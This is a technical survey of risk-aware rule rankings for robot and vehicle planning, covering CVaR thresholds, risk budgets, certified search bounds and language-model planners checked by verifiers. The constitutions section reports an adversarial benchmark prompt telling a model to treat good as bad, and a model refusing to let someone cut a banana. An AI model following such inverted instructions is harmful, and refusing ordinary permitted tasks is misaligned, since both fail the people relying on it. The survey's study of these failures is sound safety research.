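*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, which Wongpiromsarn published in March 2026, uses thresholds. The designer gives each rule a risk measure, which turns a plan's possible violation scores into one number, and a threshold γ. The plan's new score on the rule is its excess risk:

max(risk − γ, 0)

All plans at or below the threshold score 0, so the lower rules can decide between them.

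Suppose a plan has a violation score of 0 in 95% of cases, 10 in 4% and 100 in 1%. The usual risk measures give very different numbers:

- The expected value is the average over all cases, here 0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.4.
- The worst case is the highest possible score, here 100.
- Value at Risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number d for which the score is at most d with probability α or more. At level 0.95 it is 0, and at 0.98 it is 10.
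- Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) at level α is the average over the worst 1 − α of cases. At level 0.95 it is (4 × 10 + 1 × 100) / 5 = 28.

The exact definition of CVaR is the minimum, over all real numbers β, of β + E[max(score − β, 0)] / (1 − α), where E is the expected value. This definition also works when the worst fraction 1 − α of cases includes only some of the cases that share a score.

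VaR does not depend on how bad the worst cases are. If the score of 100 rose to 10,000, VaR at level 0.95 would still be 0, while CVaR would rise from 28 to 2,008. A designer who cares about the severity of rare accidents should therefore prefer CVaR. Tumato rejects any action with a listed unsafe outcome, which corresponds to using the worst case with a threshold of zero.

The excess risks are ordinary violation scores for plans, so the result is still a rulebook, and its preferences can't form a cycle. For planning, the designer can start from a rulebook that a regulator wrote for judging accidents and add a risk measure and a threshold to each rule.

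Using thresholds overcomes the argument only if some plan meets them. In a packed corridor, every plan may exceed the threshold on r1. The planner then minimises the excess, and a difference of one in a million can again determine which plan it chooses. Rounding the excess into levels, as Halder and colleagues do with their scores, would also help.

Another drawback of thresholds is that any plan that meets them all counts as optimal, even if another plan is ten times safer and just as good in every other way. To break such ties, the designer can add a second copy of the collision rule at the bottom of the ranking, with a threshold of zero.

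### A car passing pedestrians

Wongpiromsarn's example is a car travelling at 15 m/s, which is also the speed limit. Some pedestrians are walking on the pavement 25 m ahead. The car has four options:

- Keep speed: continue at 15 m/s in the centre of the lane.
- Ease off: brake gently, at 1 m/s².
- Stop: brake at 4.5 m/s² and halt before reaching the pedestrians.
- Move over: keep speed but shift 1 m sideways, far enough to miss anyone who steps out.

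The model includes pedestrians' reactions because someone who wants to cross may think a slowing car is giving way. It has four scenarios, and the table shows when a pedestrian steps into the road.

| Scenario | Probability | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop | Move over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps out | 0.98 | no | no | no | no |
| Someone steps out whatever the car does | 0.001 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
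| Someone steps out if the car slows at all | 0.009 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Someone steps out if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 0.01 | no | no | yes | no |
| Total chance that someone steps out | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Below them are traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are not ranked against each other. The collision score is the squared speed at impact, and the lane-keeping score is the distance from the lane's centre in metres. The traffic-flow score is how far the car's lowest speed falls below the limit, and the comfort score is the square of how far its deceleration exceeds a comfortable 1 m/s².

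| Option | Collision score if someone steps out | Lane | Flow | Comfort | Expected collision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 × 225 = 0.225 |
| Ease off | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 0.01 × 175 = 1.75 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 | 0 |
| Move over | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Easing off has the worst expected collision score. It reduces the squared speed at impact by 22%, from 15² = 225 to 225 − 2 × 1 × 25 = 175, but makes a collision ten times as likely. If the model had ignored the pedestrians' reactions and used a collision probability of 0.001 for every option, easing off would have scored 0.175 and looked safer than keeping speed.

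The best option depends on the measure and threshold for collisions. In the next table, the lane threshold is below 1 m and the flow and comfort thresholds are zero.

| Measure for collisions | Threshold | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | below 0.225 | Stop |
| Expected value | 0.225 or more | Keep speed |
| VaR at level 0.999 | 0 | Keep speed |
| VaR at a level above 0.999 | 0 | Stop |
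| Worst case | below 175 | Stop |
| Worst case | from 175 to just below 225 | Ease off |
| Worst case | 225 or more | Keep speed |
| CVaR at level 0.9988 | from 175 to just below 187.5 | Ease off |

VaR at level 0.999 with a threshold of zero is the same as a chance constraint, which here limits the probability of a collision to 0.001. Keeping speed barely meets this limit. If its collision probability were 0.0011, its VaR would jump from 0 to 225 and the car would stop instead. The designer therefore needs an accurate estimate of this small probability, but even 100,000 simulated approaches would produce only about 100 collisions, give or take 10.

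*Risk-Aware Rulebooks* also suggests using CVaR at a level α above 174.775/175, or about 0.9987, to make easing off the best option. This also requires a suitable threshold. With a threshold of zero, the car would stop, because stopping has no collision risk. Above level 0.99, easing off has a CVaR of 175, since every case in the tail is a collision. Up to level 0.999, keeping speed has a CVaR of 0.225/(1 − α). For easing off to be chosen, the threshold must be at least 175, so that easing off meets it, but below the CVaR of keeping speed. At level 0.9988, that CVaR is 0.225/0.0012 = 187.5, so a threshold of 180 works but 200 is too high.

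Probably no one would choose such a threshold, because it would count a car as acceptably safe even if the car was certain to hit a pedestrian at 13.2 m/s (about 48 km/h), which gives a CVaR of 175. The same objection applies to the worst-case measure. Designers should therefore work out what kind of accident each threshold would allow before approving it.

The lane threshold matters even more. If it is 1 m or higher, moving over meets every threshold and is optimal in every row of the table. But the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn mentions an incident in Romania in which a Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road, and hit an oncoming car. A designer who relaxes the lane rule has to make sure the collision rule covers other vehicles too.

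After an accident, someone may point out that another option would have done better on some rule in the scenario that actually happened. Wongpiromsarn proves that if the car's choice was optimal, at least one of three replies applies: scenarios in which the other option does better on that rule had zero probability, the chosen option met its threshold on that rule, or the other option could have done worse on some rule that is not lower in priority. The proof requires a risk measure that always falls when a plan's scores improve in some cases and worsen in none. Expected value has this property, but the other three measures do not, because each can ignore improvements in part of the distribution.

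### Many small risks

Suppose the hospital limits the chance of a collision to 0.001 per trip, and each of ten trips has a chance of 0.0009. Every trip meets the limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision in the ten trips is 1 − 0.9991¹⁰, or about 0.009, which is nine times the per-trip limit. At 40 such trips a day, the robot would average about 13 collisions a year.

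The problem is worst with VaR. At level 0.999, each trip has a VaR of zero, so the ten VaRs sum to zero. But the total score over the ten trips has a positive VaR, because the chance of completing all ten without a collision is only 0.991. The CVaR of the total never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. Expected values add up exactly, so they are the easiest to track over a long mission.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2019) answers Smith and Jackson by arguing that moral constraints protect individual people. On this view, the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent does not matter, because neither skier faces too high a risk of being shot while innocent. If the robot passes ten different patients, each faces a risk of 0.0009, which is within the limit. But if it passes the same patient ten times, that patient faces a risk of 0.009.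 The individualist answer therefore supports limiting the total risk to each person, which a limit on each trip does not do. The hospital would also have good reason to care about 13 collisions a year, even if they involved 13 different people.

Whether a plan stays within limits on separate risks also depends on how the designer divides the risks. Suppose a trip past twenty patients has a 1% chance of a collision, spread evenly among them, and each rule has a limit of 0.1%. The trip fails if one rule covers all the patients, but passes if each patient has a separate rule, because each risk is then only 0.05%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises this kind of objection to decision theories that ignore possibilities below some probability, and argues that ignoring even extremely remote ones makes it much harder to decide rationally.

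The natural solution is to set a risk budget for the whole mission. The chance of at least one collision is never more than the sum of the chances on each trip, so the hospital can keep the total risk of ten trips within 0.001 by allowing 0.0001 for each. The shares need not be equal. If nine trips through empty corridors each carry a risk of 0.00005, the planner can allow 0.00055 for the tenth trip, through a crowded one.

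A budget is better than a limit on each trip, but the designer has to decide what period it covers. A robot whose budget resets every midnight can use up the full 0.001 each day, which gives a risk of about 0.3 over a year. A budget for the robot's whole life avoids this, but the robot may use it up early and then have to refuse an urgent delivery. The robot also has to count the risk from earlier trips, even if nothing went wrong. Otherwise it could take a risk of 0.001 on every trip, and the budget would not limit its total risk.

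It is probably most sensible to set the budget for the period over which the hospital has to answer for its accidents, and derive the limits for single trips from it. If the hospital accepts an average of one collision a year over 14,600 trips, the risk per trip can average about 0.00007, one-thirteenth of 0.0009. A separate budget for each patient would keep the planner from concentrating the risk on someone whose bed is in a busy corridor.

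Expected values also make the search easier. Existing planning algorithms for rulebooks require scores that add up along the path, and according to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks*, this restricts them to expected values when outcomes are uncertain.

### An algorithm with certified bounds

In September 2026, Wongpiromsarn published such a method in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*. It represents a policy as a list of numbers that determine how the robot acts, such as the points that shape a car's path. The risk on each rule is a black box, meaning the planner can find the risk of any particular policy, perhaps by simulation, but has no formula for it.

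The algorithm assumes that each risk function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that changing the policy by a distance D changes the risk by at most L × D for a known constant L. It divides the possible policies into boxes and evaluates the risk at the centre of each box. Adding and subtracting L times the box's radius then gives upper and lower limits on the risk of every policy in the box. For a policy made up of d numbers, the algorithm takes the radius to be √d/2 times the box's longest side.

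Suppose the policy is just the robot's speed, between 0 and 2 m/s, and the threshold is 5 collisions per million trips. The collision risk changes by at most 6 per million trips for each 1 m/s change in speed.

| Speeds (m/s) | Risk at the centre (per million) | Bounds (per million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 4 | Every speed meets the threshold |
| 1 to 2 | 7 | 4 to 10 | Uncertain, so split the box |
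| 1 to 1.5 | 5.5 | 4 to 7 | Still uncertain |
| 1.5 to 2 | 8.5 | 7 to 10 | Discard |

The algorithm takes the rules in order of priority. Once it finds a policy that meets the threshold on a rule, it gains nothing by lowering the risk further, so it only has to discard the boxes that certainly exceed the threshold and split the uncertain ones.

If the algorithm has not found such a policy, it uses branch and bound. The lowest excess risk among the policies it has tried is an upper bound on the minimum, so it discards any box whose lower bound is higher. The smallest lower bound among the remaining boxes is a lower bound on the minimum, and the difference between these upper and lower bounds is the certified gap. The algorithm then moves on to the next rule, considering only policies whose excess risk on the rule it just finished is no higher than the lowest it found.

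This makes it an anytime algorithm, meaning the planner can stop it whenever time runs out and still get a policy, with a gap for each rule. Each gap shrinks to zero as computing time increases, under further assumptions about the shape of the policy space and how well the algorithm samples it.

The gap for a lower rule compares the policy only with others that the algorithm kept at earlier stages. Suppose policy A has excess risks of (0, 5, 0) on three rules and policy B has (0.1, 4, 100). If the algorithm has tried only B when it runs out of time on the first rule, it keeps both. It then discards A because B does better on the second rule, and returns B with certified gaps of 0.1, 0 and 0. The true ranked optimum is A, whose excess risk on the third rule is 100 lower. The paper states that the policies the algorithm keeps always include the true optimum, but this example shows that they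 may not when a higher rule has a gap. The guarantee about the gaps still holds. If the algorithm finds a policy that meets the threshold on the first rule, the gap there is zero and that rule can't cause this problem.

Wongpiromsarn first tested the algorithm on a two-number problem with a known answer. The algorithm reached the same gap as a version of ordinary branch and bound that also used the threshold. It narrowed the region of possible optimal policies much faster because it always splits the widest remaining box, whereas the ordinary method splits the most promising one. A search over a regular grid found comparably good policies but couldn't provide a certified gap.

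The second test was a simulated highway merge. A car had five seconds to move into a gap between two others, one starting 45 m ahead and the other 35 m behind. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, were to avoid collisions, not to make the rear car brake hard, to keep a three-second headway and to drive comfortably. Risk for the first three rules was measured by CVaR over 200 simulated scenarios, using the worst 5% for collisions and the worst 10% for the other two. In each scenario, the other drivers could react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. Eight numbers determined the car's path.

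The algorithm started from a smooth path that ignored the other cars. That path exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 m/s² and scored 0.6 on comfort. The final path met the first three thresholds and scored 0.40 on comfort. The algorithm found it within 22 milliseconds, under the limit of 50 milliseconds that would allow it to plan 20 times a second.

That time does not include the simulations. Each run made about 370 risk evaluations, and evaluating any of the first three rules required simulating 200 scenarios. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulator in practice, but its errors would then affect the bounds, which do not yet account for them.

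The "certified" bounds in this test were also less than certain, because the true Lipschitz constants were unknown. Wongpiromsarn estimated them from the steepest change between sampled pairs of policies and multiplied the result by a safety factor. If the risk changes faster than this anywhere, the algorithm may discard a box that contains the best policy. The paper also gives no lower bound for comfort, so 0.40 may be far from the best possible score. Eight dimensions are a lot for this method, since halving the space once in each dimension produces 256 boxes.

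Using only 200 scenarios is a bigger concern for safety. If a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 scenarios contains one. Even if one does, the policy could still meet the threshold, which allows an average overlap between vehicles of 1.5 cm over the worst ten scenarios. A 15 cm overlap in one scenario and none in the others would pass. The test shows that the algorithm can search quickly, but the collision estimates are too coarse to show that a merge is safe.

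### Ranked goals in Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) specifies the probability of each action's results, so the planner can calculate how likely a policy is to produce each outcome. The designer still has to decide how to rank policies from a ranking of outcomes.

The simplest way to choose between policies when outcomes are uncertain is to put the probabilities themselves in priority order. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) describes earlier work that first maximises the probability of completing the task, then the probability of making progress, and only then minimises the expected cost. The problem with this strict priority is that a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9001 beats one that succeeds with probability 0.9, even if its expected cost is a thousand times as high.

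Li and colleagues instead rank the outcomes and minimise an expected score. Their language adds two connectives to LTL for finite traces. One means "the first if possible, otherwise at least the second". The other joins two preferences and gives priority to the first. A designer could ask the hospital robot to deliver medicine in person or else leave it with a nurse and, with lower priority, to finish at its charger or else in the lobby. There are four acceptable outcomes, which get scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

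| Delivery | Final position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Charger | 0.2 |
| In person | Lobby | 0.4 |
| With a nurse | Charger | 0.6 |
| With a nurse | Lobby | 0.8 |
| Any outcome that fails either part | | 1 |

The planner turns the formula into an automaton whose weights add up to these scores. It then combines the automaton with the MDP and uses standard MDP methods to find the policy with the lowest expected score.

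The scores rank outcomes strictly when the outcomes are certain, but averaging them over uncertain outcomes turns the ranking into a weighted trade-off. Suppose one policy always delivers in person and parks in the lobby, with an expected score of 0.4. Another delivers in person and returns to the charger 80% of the time but delivers nothing the other 20%. Its expected score is lower, at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, so the planner prefers it. The robot would accept a one-in-five chance of not delivering to the patient in order to return to the charger more often. The method may suit a choice between tasks of similar importance, but it is a poor way to rank safety above convenience.

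Rahmani and colleagues allow incomparable outcomes and do not reduce them to a single number. They compare two policies by the probability each gives to certain sets of outcomes. One policy dominates another if it gives every one of these sets at least as high a probability, and at least one of them a higher probability. A "most preferred policy" is one that no other policy dominates. There may be many such policies that are incomparable with one another.

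The result depends on which sets the planner compares, and they offer three choices:

- The strong order uses every set that contains, along with each outcome, all the outcomes preferable to it.
- The weak order uses, for each outcome, the set of outcomes that are at least as good.
- The weak\* order uses, for each outcome, the set of all outcomes except that one and those worse than it.

Their worked example has one best outcome, one worst and two incomparable ones in between, which is also the structure of the preferences for the robot bee. Using the bee's outcomes, two of the policies in the example have these probabilities:

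| Outcome | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|
| Tulips first, then another flower | 0 | 0.3 |
| Two kinds, not starting with tulips | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Only tulips | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only daisies, only orchids or nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The weak order ranks C above B, while the weak\* order ranks B above C. Both policies have a 0.5 chance of achieving either the best outcome or the second in the table, and a 0.3 chance of achieving either the best or the third. The weak order also compares the chance of the best outcome, which is higher for C, whereas the weak\* order compares the chance of avoiding the worst, which is higher for B. The strong order includes both comparisons, so the two policies are incomparable under it. The choice of order adds an attitude to risk to the owner's ranking of the outcomes, which is the same in all three cases.

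To find a most preferred policy, the planner combines the MDP with an automaton that tracks which goals the robot has achieved. It treats the probability of each set as a separate objective. Any solver that finds Pareto-optimal policies can then compute the policy.

If the designer ranks all the outcomes in a single line, the three orders agree, but they still may not determine which policy to choose. Suppose one policy gives equal chances of the best and worst of three outcomes, while another guarantees the middle one. Neither dominates the other, so both can be most preferred. If the worst outcome is an injury, the designer should first set a maximum probability for it, then compare only the policies that stay within that limit.

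## Starting from plain-language rules and language-model planners

Hospitals write their rules as sentences, such as "keep clear of patients", which the planners described so far cannot read. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that in 2009 roboticists saw no way to program a robot with Asimov's laws, since the laws are written in English. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to respond to written instructions, have changed this. They can translate a sentence into a formal rule, and they can also write the robot's plan. Designers combine them with safety rules in three ways:

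| Arrangement | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A language model translates the rules, and a conventional planner plans | Every plan obeys the translated rules, if the planner is sound | The translation may not mean what the author meant |
| A language model proposes plans, and a verifier checks them | Every accepted plan obeys the formal rules | The formal rules may be wrong, and the model may never propose an acceptable plan |
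| The rules stay in plain language, and a language model follows or inspects them | Nothing about any particular plan | The model may overlook or misread a rule |

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. The first two arrangements can offer formal guarantees, but only about the formal version of the rules. A designer using the third has only test results.

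### One rule, translated badly twice

Suppose the hospital wants the robot to hand medicine to a patient called Ann in her room, and gives a language model the rule "keep clear of patients". The model might translate it into this PDDL3 constraint:

```
(forall (?p - patient)
  (always (not (in-room-with ?p))))
```

This is too strict. The robot has to enter Ann's room to deliver the medicine, and Ann is in it, so no plan exists. The model might instead write:

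```
(forall (?p - patient)
  (always (not (touching ?p))))
```

This is too loose, because the planner can now send the robot down the direct corridor, as in P1, where it passes 20 cm inside the waiting patients' clearance. The nurse who wrote the rule would reject this plan even though it is legal.

Both translations are valid PDDL3, so both pass a syntax check. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two translators from 2025 that produce syntactically valid temporal logic. Valid syntax is necessary, but it doesn't show that a formula means what its author intended.

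If the strict version is a hard constraint, the planner reports that it has no plan, so the failure is visible. If the designer instead puts it at the top of a ranking and scores it by the seconds spent in a room with a patient, the planner returns P4 as its best plan, and the robot stays in the pharmacy without any error message.

Two example plans are enough to catch both mistakes. Before the translation, the nurse says that a normal delivery to Ann should pass and that P1 should fail. The strict version fails the first test and the loose version fails the second. A third version passes both:

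```
(forall (?p - patient)
  (always (or (recipient ?p) (not (crowding ?p)))))
```

However, this one would let the robot run into Ann, so the designer has to keep the rule against touching as well.

The right translation of a rule also depends on where the robot works. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a factory might want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to work close to people. A translator therefore needs information about the site as well as the wording of the rule.

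In a demonstration with a small robot arm that stacks blocks, Xu and colleagues use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to translate the whole problem into PDDL3. The model receives a photograph of the blocks, a picture of the goal and a plain-language description of the safety constraints. A verifier later checks every plan against the resulting PDDL3 problem, so if the model leaves out a constraint, the verifier will accept plans that break it. The paper reports how many plans the verifier accepted, but not how often the PDDL3 problem matched the request.

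### A language model plans and a verifier checks

Conventional planners are sound, but one reason to let a language model plan is speed on large problems. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two conventional planners, OPTIC and Fast Downward, on 48 deliberately hard problems in each of two domains, with a limit of 300 seconds. GPT-5.2 solved all of them, in about 102 seconds each on average. OPTIC solved 46% in one domain and 65% in the other, and Fast Downward solved 27% and 15%.

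A language model gives no guarantee that its next plan will be legal, so a verifier has to check each one. In Xu and colleagues' version, the verifier stops at the first failure:

1. It rejects the plan if it cannot read it or if the plan contains unknown actions or objects.
2. It simulates the plan from the initial state and rejects it if an action's precondition is false.
3. It rejects the plan if the resulting states break a safety constraint.
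4. It rejects the plan if the final state does not meet the goal.

The program sends the error back to the language model, which tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out. Two early examples of this kind of checking date from 2024. Safety Chip translated plain-language constraints into LTL and blocked actions that would break them. ISR-LLM had the model revise its plans in response to errors.

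SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa, which share several authors, also use the verifier in training, so that small models write better plans on the first attempt. Both use four simple domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects between rooms, and collecting spanners to tighten nuts. The constraints specify, for example, which nut the worker must tighten first.

For SafeGen-LLM, OPTIC solved 1,000 constrained problems per domain, and a checking program called VAL confirmed the solutions. The language model first learned to imitate half of these plans. On the other half, it wrote several plans of its own for each problem, and training made the plans that VAL rated above the group's average more likely. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, had these results on 200 new problems from the same domains:

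| Stage | Success | Plans that failed on a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| After imitation | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| After training on its own plans | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| The same model, given the problems in plain language | 84.0% | 4.0% |

Eight plans failed on a safety constraint when the problems were written in plain language, compared with one when they were written in PDDL3. The experimenters converted the plain-language problems from PDDL3, so every constraint was already precise, and a nurse's own wording would probably cause more mistakes.

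Fan and colleagues then added SafePilot, which runs the verifier loop, and success rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 attempts per problem. Without the training, the same loop reached only 25%, which supports their argument that a verifier cannot make up for a poor planner. Their claim to outperform leading commercial models is weaker, because that comparison included only one commercial model, GPT-5 Nano, which is small and received no examples. GPT-5 Nano solved 94% of the object-carrying problems but only 18% of the block-stacking ones.

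SLoSa's main addition is a filter on the training problems. A planner first solves each problem without any safety constraint. SLoSa then adds a constraint and keeps the problem only if the first plan breaks it and another plan satisfies it. This prevents the model from scoring well by ignoring the constraints.

They tested the filter by training the same small model on three sets of plans, using imitation alone. After training on problems without constraints, 80% of the plans that reached the goal broke a constraint. This share fell to 5.4% when half of the training problems had a constraint that changed the plan, and to 0.8% when all of them did. The second drop is only from six illegal plans to one, and the uncertainty ranges for the overall success rates, 53% and 59%, overlap.

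After the full training, SLoSa's three models solved 70.5%, 74.0% and 76.0% of 200 test problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31.0%. No model in this test could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which puts general-purpose models at a disadvantage. Only 0.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans failed on a safety constraint, but this doesn't show that it plans safely, because another 73% failed on a precondition and the verifier never checked those for safety.

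With up to three rounds, the verifier loop raised the 74.0% model's score to 77.5%. That left 45 problems without an accepted plan, although every problem had a legal one. The loop is therefore sound but incomplete, and a hospital robot using it might often fail to find a delivery route.

SLoSa's models can run on a robot's own computer. On a Jetson Orin, a small board for robots, they drew 18 to 26 watts and took 16 to 22 seconds to produce a typical plan. That is fast enough to choose a route but far too slow to react to a patient who steps backwards.

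In the demonstration with the robot arm, the verifier accepted 19 of the best model's 30 plans, and the arm completed 14 of these. The other five failed because the arm placed a block imprecisely or could not reach the top of the stack. The verifier could not have prevented these failures, because its model of the blocks did not include placement errors or the limits of the arm's reach.

### Rules that stay in plain language

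Sermanet and colleagues use plain-language rules without translating them. They put a list of these rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of a model's prompt and ask the model whether an instruction violates it. They generate many of the rules automatically. One model starts from a photograph of an ordinary room and proposes a hazard to add, such as a chainsaw, and another model edits the picture to include it. The first model then writes unsafe instructions for the new scene and a rule that would prevent them, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

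In a further step, called auto-amending, a model generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, then rewrites the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law might forbid a robot surgeon from making the first cut in a life-saving operation, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

To compare constitutions, they built ASIMOV, a benchmark of scenes and instructions, and measured how often a model's verdicts agreed with people's. They also ran an adversarial version in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

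| Constitution | Length (characters) | Agreement, normal | Agreement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| The Three Laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Best generated constitution | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The best constitution averages 84.3% over the two versions. It protects a misled model much better than Asimov's laws do, but in normal use it scores only 2.6 percentage points higher, despite being about 800 times as long. About one in eight of the model's verdicts in normal use still differs from people's. The score without a constitution is not quite comparable, because the model then had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable.

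Plain-language rules can be too strict as well. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. Unlike an error in a PDDL3 formula, this mistake may not recur in the next scene, so a designer cannot find it by reading the rule. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

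A later version of the benchmark tests whether models obey limits on the robot's body. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, give a model a picture and a rule, such as that the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kg. The model has to point to objects the robot may handle, and fails if any point falls on a forbidden one. Across 164 pairs of pictures and rules, leading models of 2025 failed between 38.6% and 75% of the time. A robotics model trained on 200 further pairs failed less often than any of the others. It learned to list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering, and its reasoning became half as long.

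Newer models may do better. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims significant gains in following safety instructions and in responding to people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests models that direct a robot's other software. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark measures whether these models refuse tasks that break operating limits, stop the robot in an emergency, avoid giving it tasks it probably cannot do, and ask people for help when an instruction is unclear.

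But the terms of use in the new model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibit safety-critical work and list healthcare as an example, which seems to exclude the hospital robot. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that earlier models' ability to stop when someone comes near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Choosing the relevant rules and inspecting the plan

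Another problem with a long list of rules is that most of them are irrelevant to any one task. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of 93 plain-language rules for robots that work at tables. A small trained program selects the rules that apply to the current task and scene. GPT-5.5 then writes a plan with those rules in its prompt, and another model, the inspector, passes or fails the plan.

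If the plan fails, the inspector writes a corrected list of rules and GPT-5.5 plans again. After three failures, the robot calls a person. In one test, the robot had to put a ball into a brush pot with a bottle standing nearby. With the safety rules, its plan was to move the bottle out of the way first.

Rule selection is the weakest part. On 150 tasks in new scenes, the program found 37.5% of the rules people had marked as applicable, and it selected exactly the right set only four times. Choosing the rules whose wording was most similar to the task did worse, finding 24.3%. A rule the program misses reaches the planner only if the inspector restores it. If "keep clear of patients" were in such a library, the hospital should include it in every prompt and let the program select only among the less important rules.

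Wu and colleagues tested three models as the inspector on 390 cases. The models gave the right verdict in 90.0%, 96.7% and 97.7% of cases, so even the best one made nine errors. The paper does not report how many errors were safe plans wrongly failed and how many were unsafe plans wrongly passed. This matters because the first kind of error loses the robot some time, while the second lets it carry out an unsafe plan.

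In another experiment, the system learned from its own corrections as it worked through 50 scenes in five groups of ten. Human reviewers judged the final plan both safe and complete in 16 of the 50 scenes, with 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 in the successive groups. With groups this small, the rise at the end may be chance.

The system can also add new rules to its library without a person's approval. GPT-5.5 reviews each correction first, but the same model writes the plans, so the reviewer may miss the same problems as the planner. Wu and colleagues say their method does not replace formal verification or low-level collision avoidance.

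### What happened to the ranking

None of these systems can compare plans by a ranked set of rules:

| System | Form of the rules | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGen-LLM | PDDL3 hard constraints | None, a flat list |
| SLoSa | PDDL3 hard constraints | None, a flat list |
| Wu and colleagues' library | 93 plain-language rules | None, since the selection depends on relevance |
| Robot constitutions | Plain-language rules in a prompt | Only in the wording |
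| AgentSpec | Triggers, conditions and responses | None, a flat list |

The constitutions come closest to ranked rules. One generated rule tells the robot to put the safety of others above the completion of its own goals, and Asimov's laws are explicitly ranked. But no program calculates violation scores and compares them in order of priority. Instead, the language model processes the rules as text and outputs a decision. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting and resolving conflicts between rules to future work.

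AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, is a rule language for software agents built on language models. Each rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. Rules have no field for a rank, so a designer who wants one rule to override another has to write the exception into the conditions. Halder and colleagues consider this method cumbersome for robots.

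SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa rank kinds of failure during training. In SafeGen-LLM, a plan that breaks a safety constraint always gets a lower reward than one that attempts an impossible action. SLoSa reverses this order, because an impossible action leaves no complete plan to check. Both give a higher reward to a safe plan that misses the goal than to a plan with either of these failures.

Training pushes the model towards a higher average reward, so it doesn't give safety strict priority. In SLoSa, success earns 1, a safety violation earns about −0.5 and missing the goal safely earns about −0.2. A model that succeeds 21% of the time and breaks a constraint the other 79% averages about −0.185, which is better than the score of a model that is always safe but never reaches the goal. The verifier will still reject the illegal plans, so this is dangerous only if somebody runs the trained model without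 it.

Like any planner with only hard constraints, a verifier that only accepts or rejects plans will reject both P1 and P2. When no other plans remain, the robot has nothing to execute, however often the language model tries. The designer could instead have the verifier calculate each proposal's violation scores and keep the best plan under the ranking. But the verifier can choose only among the plans it receives. If the language model proposes P1 and P2 but not the long way round, the verifier picks P2, and the robot crosses the restricted ward unnecessarily.

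A ranked verifier can still certify part of its answer without a search, because violation scores cannot fall below zero. If the model proposes P3, which scores 0 on r1 and r2, the verifier can certify that no plan does better on either rule. To determine whether six minutes late is the best the robot can do on r3, it needs a conventional planner to search for a faster route that also keeps r1 and r2.

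## Testing the finished system

Before putting the robot to work, the hospital needs to know whether the ranked rules describe the behaviour people want and whether the robot follows them. A robot can follow a bad ranking perfectly, and it can also break good rules, for instance because it mistakes a patient for a piece of furniture.

### Comparing the rules with people's judgments

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a ranking of driving rules for self-driving cars against the judgments of 65 people. They simulated 92 traffic situations and made several videos of each, with the car driving differently in each video. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched two videos of the same situation at a time and picked the more reasonable driving. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. To take part, workers had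 to report more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America and pass a test on easy pairs.

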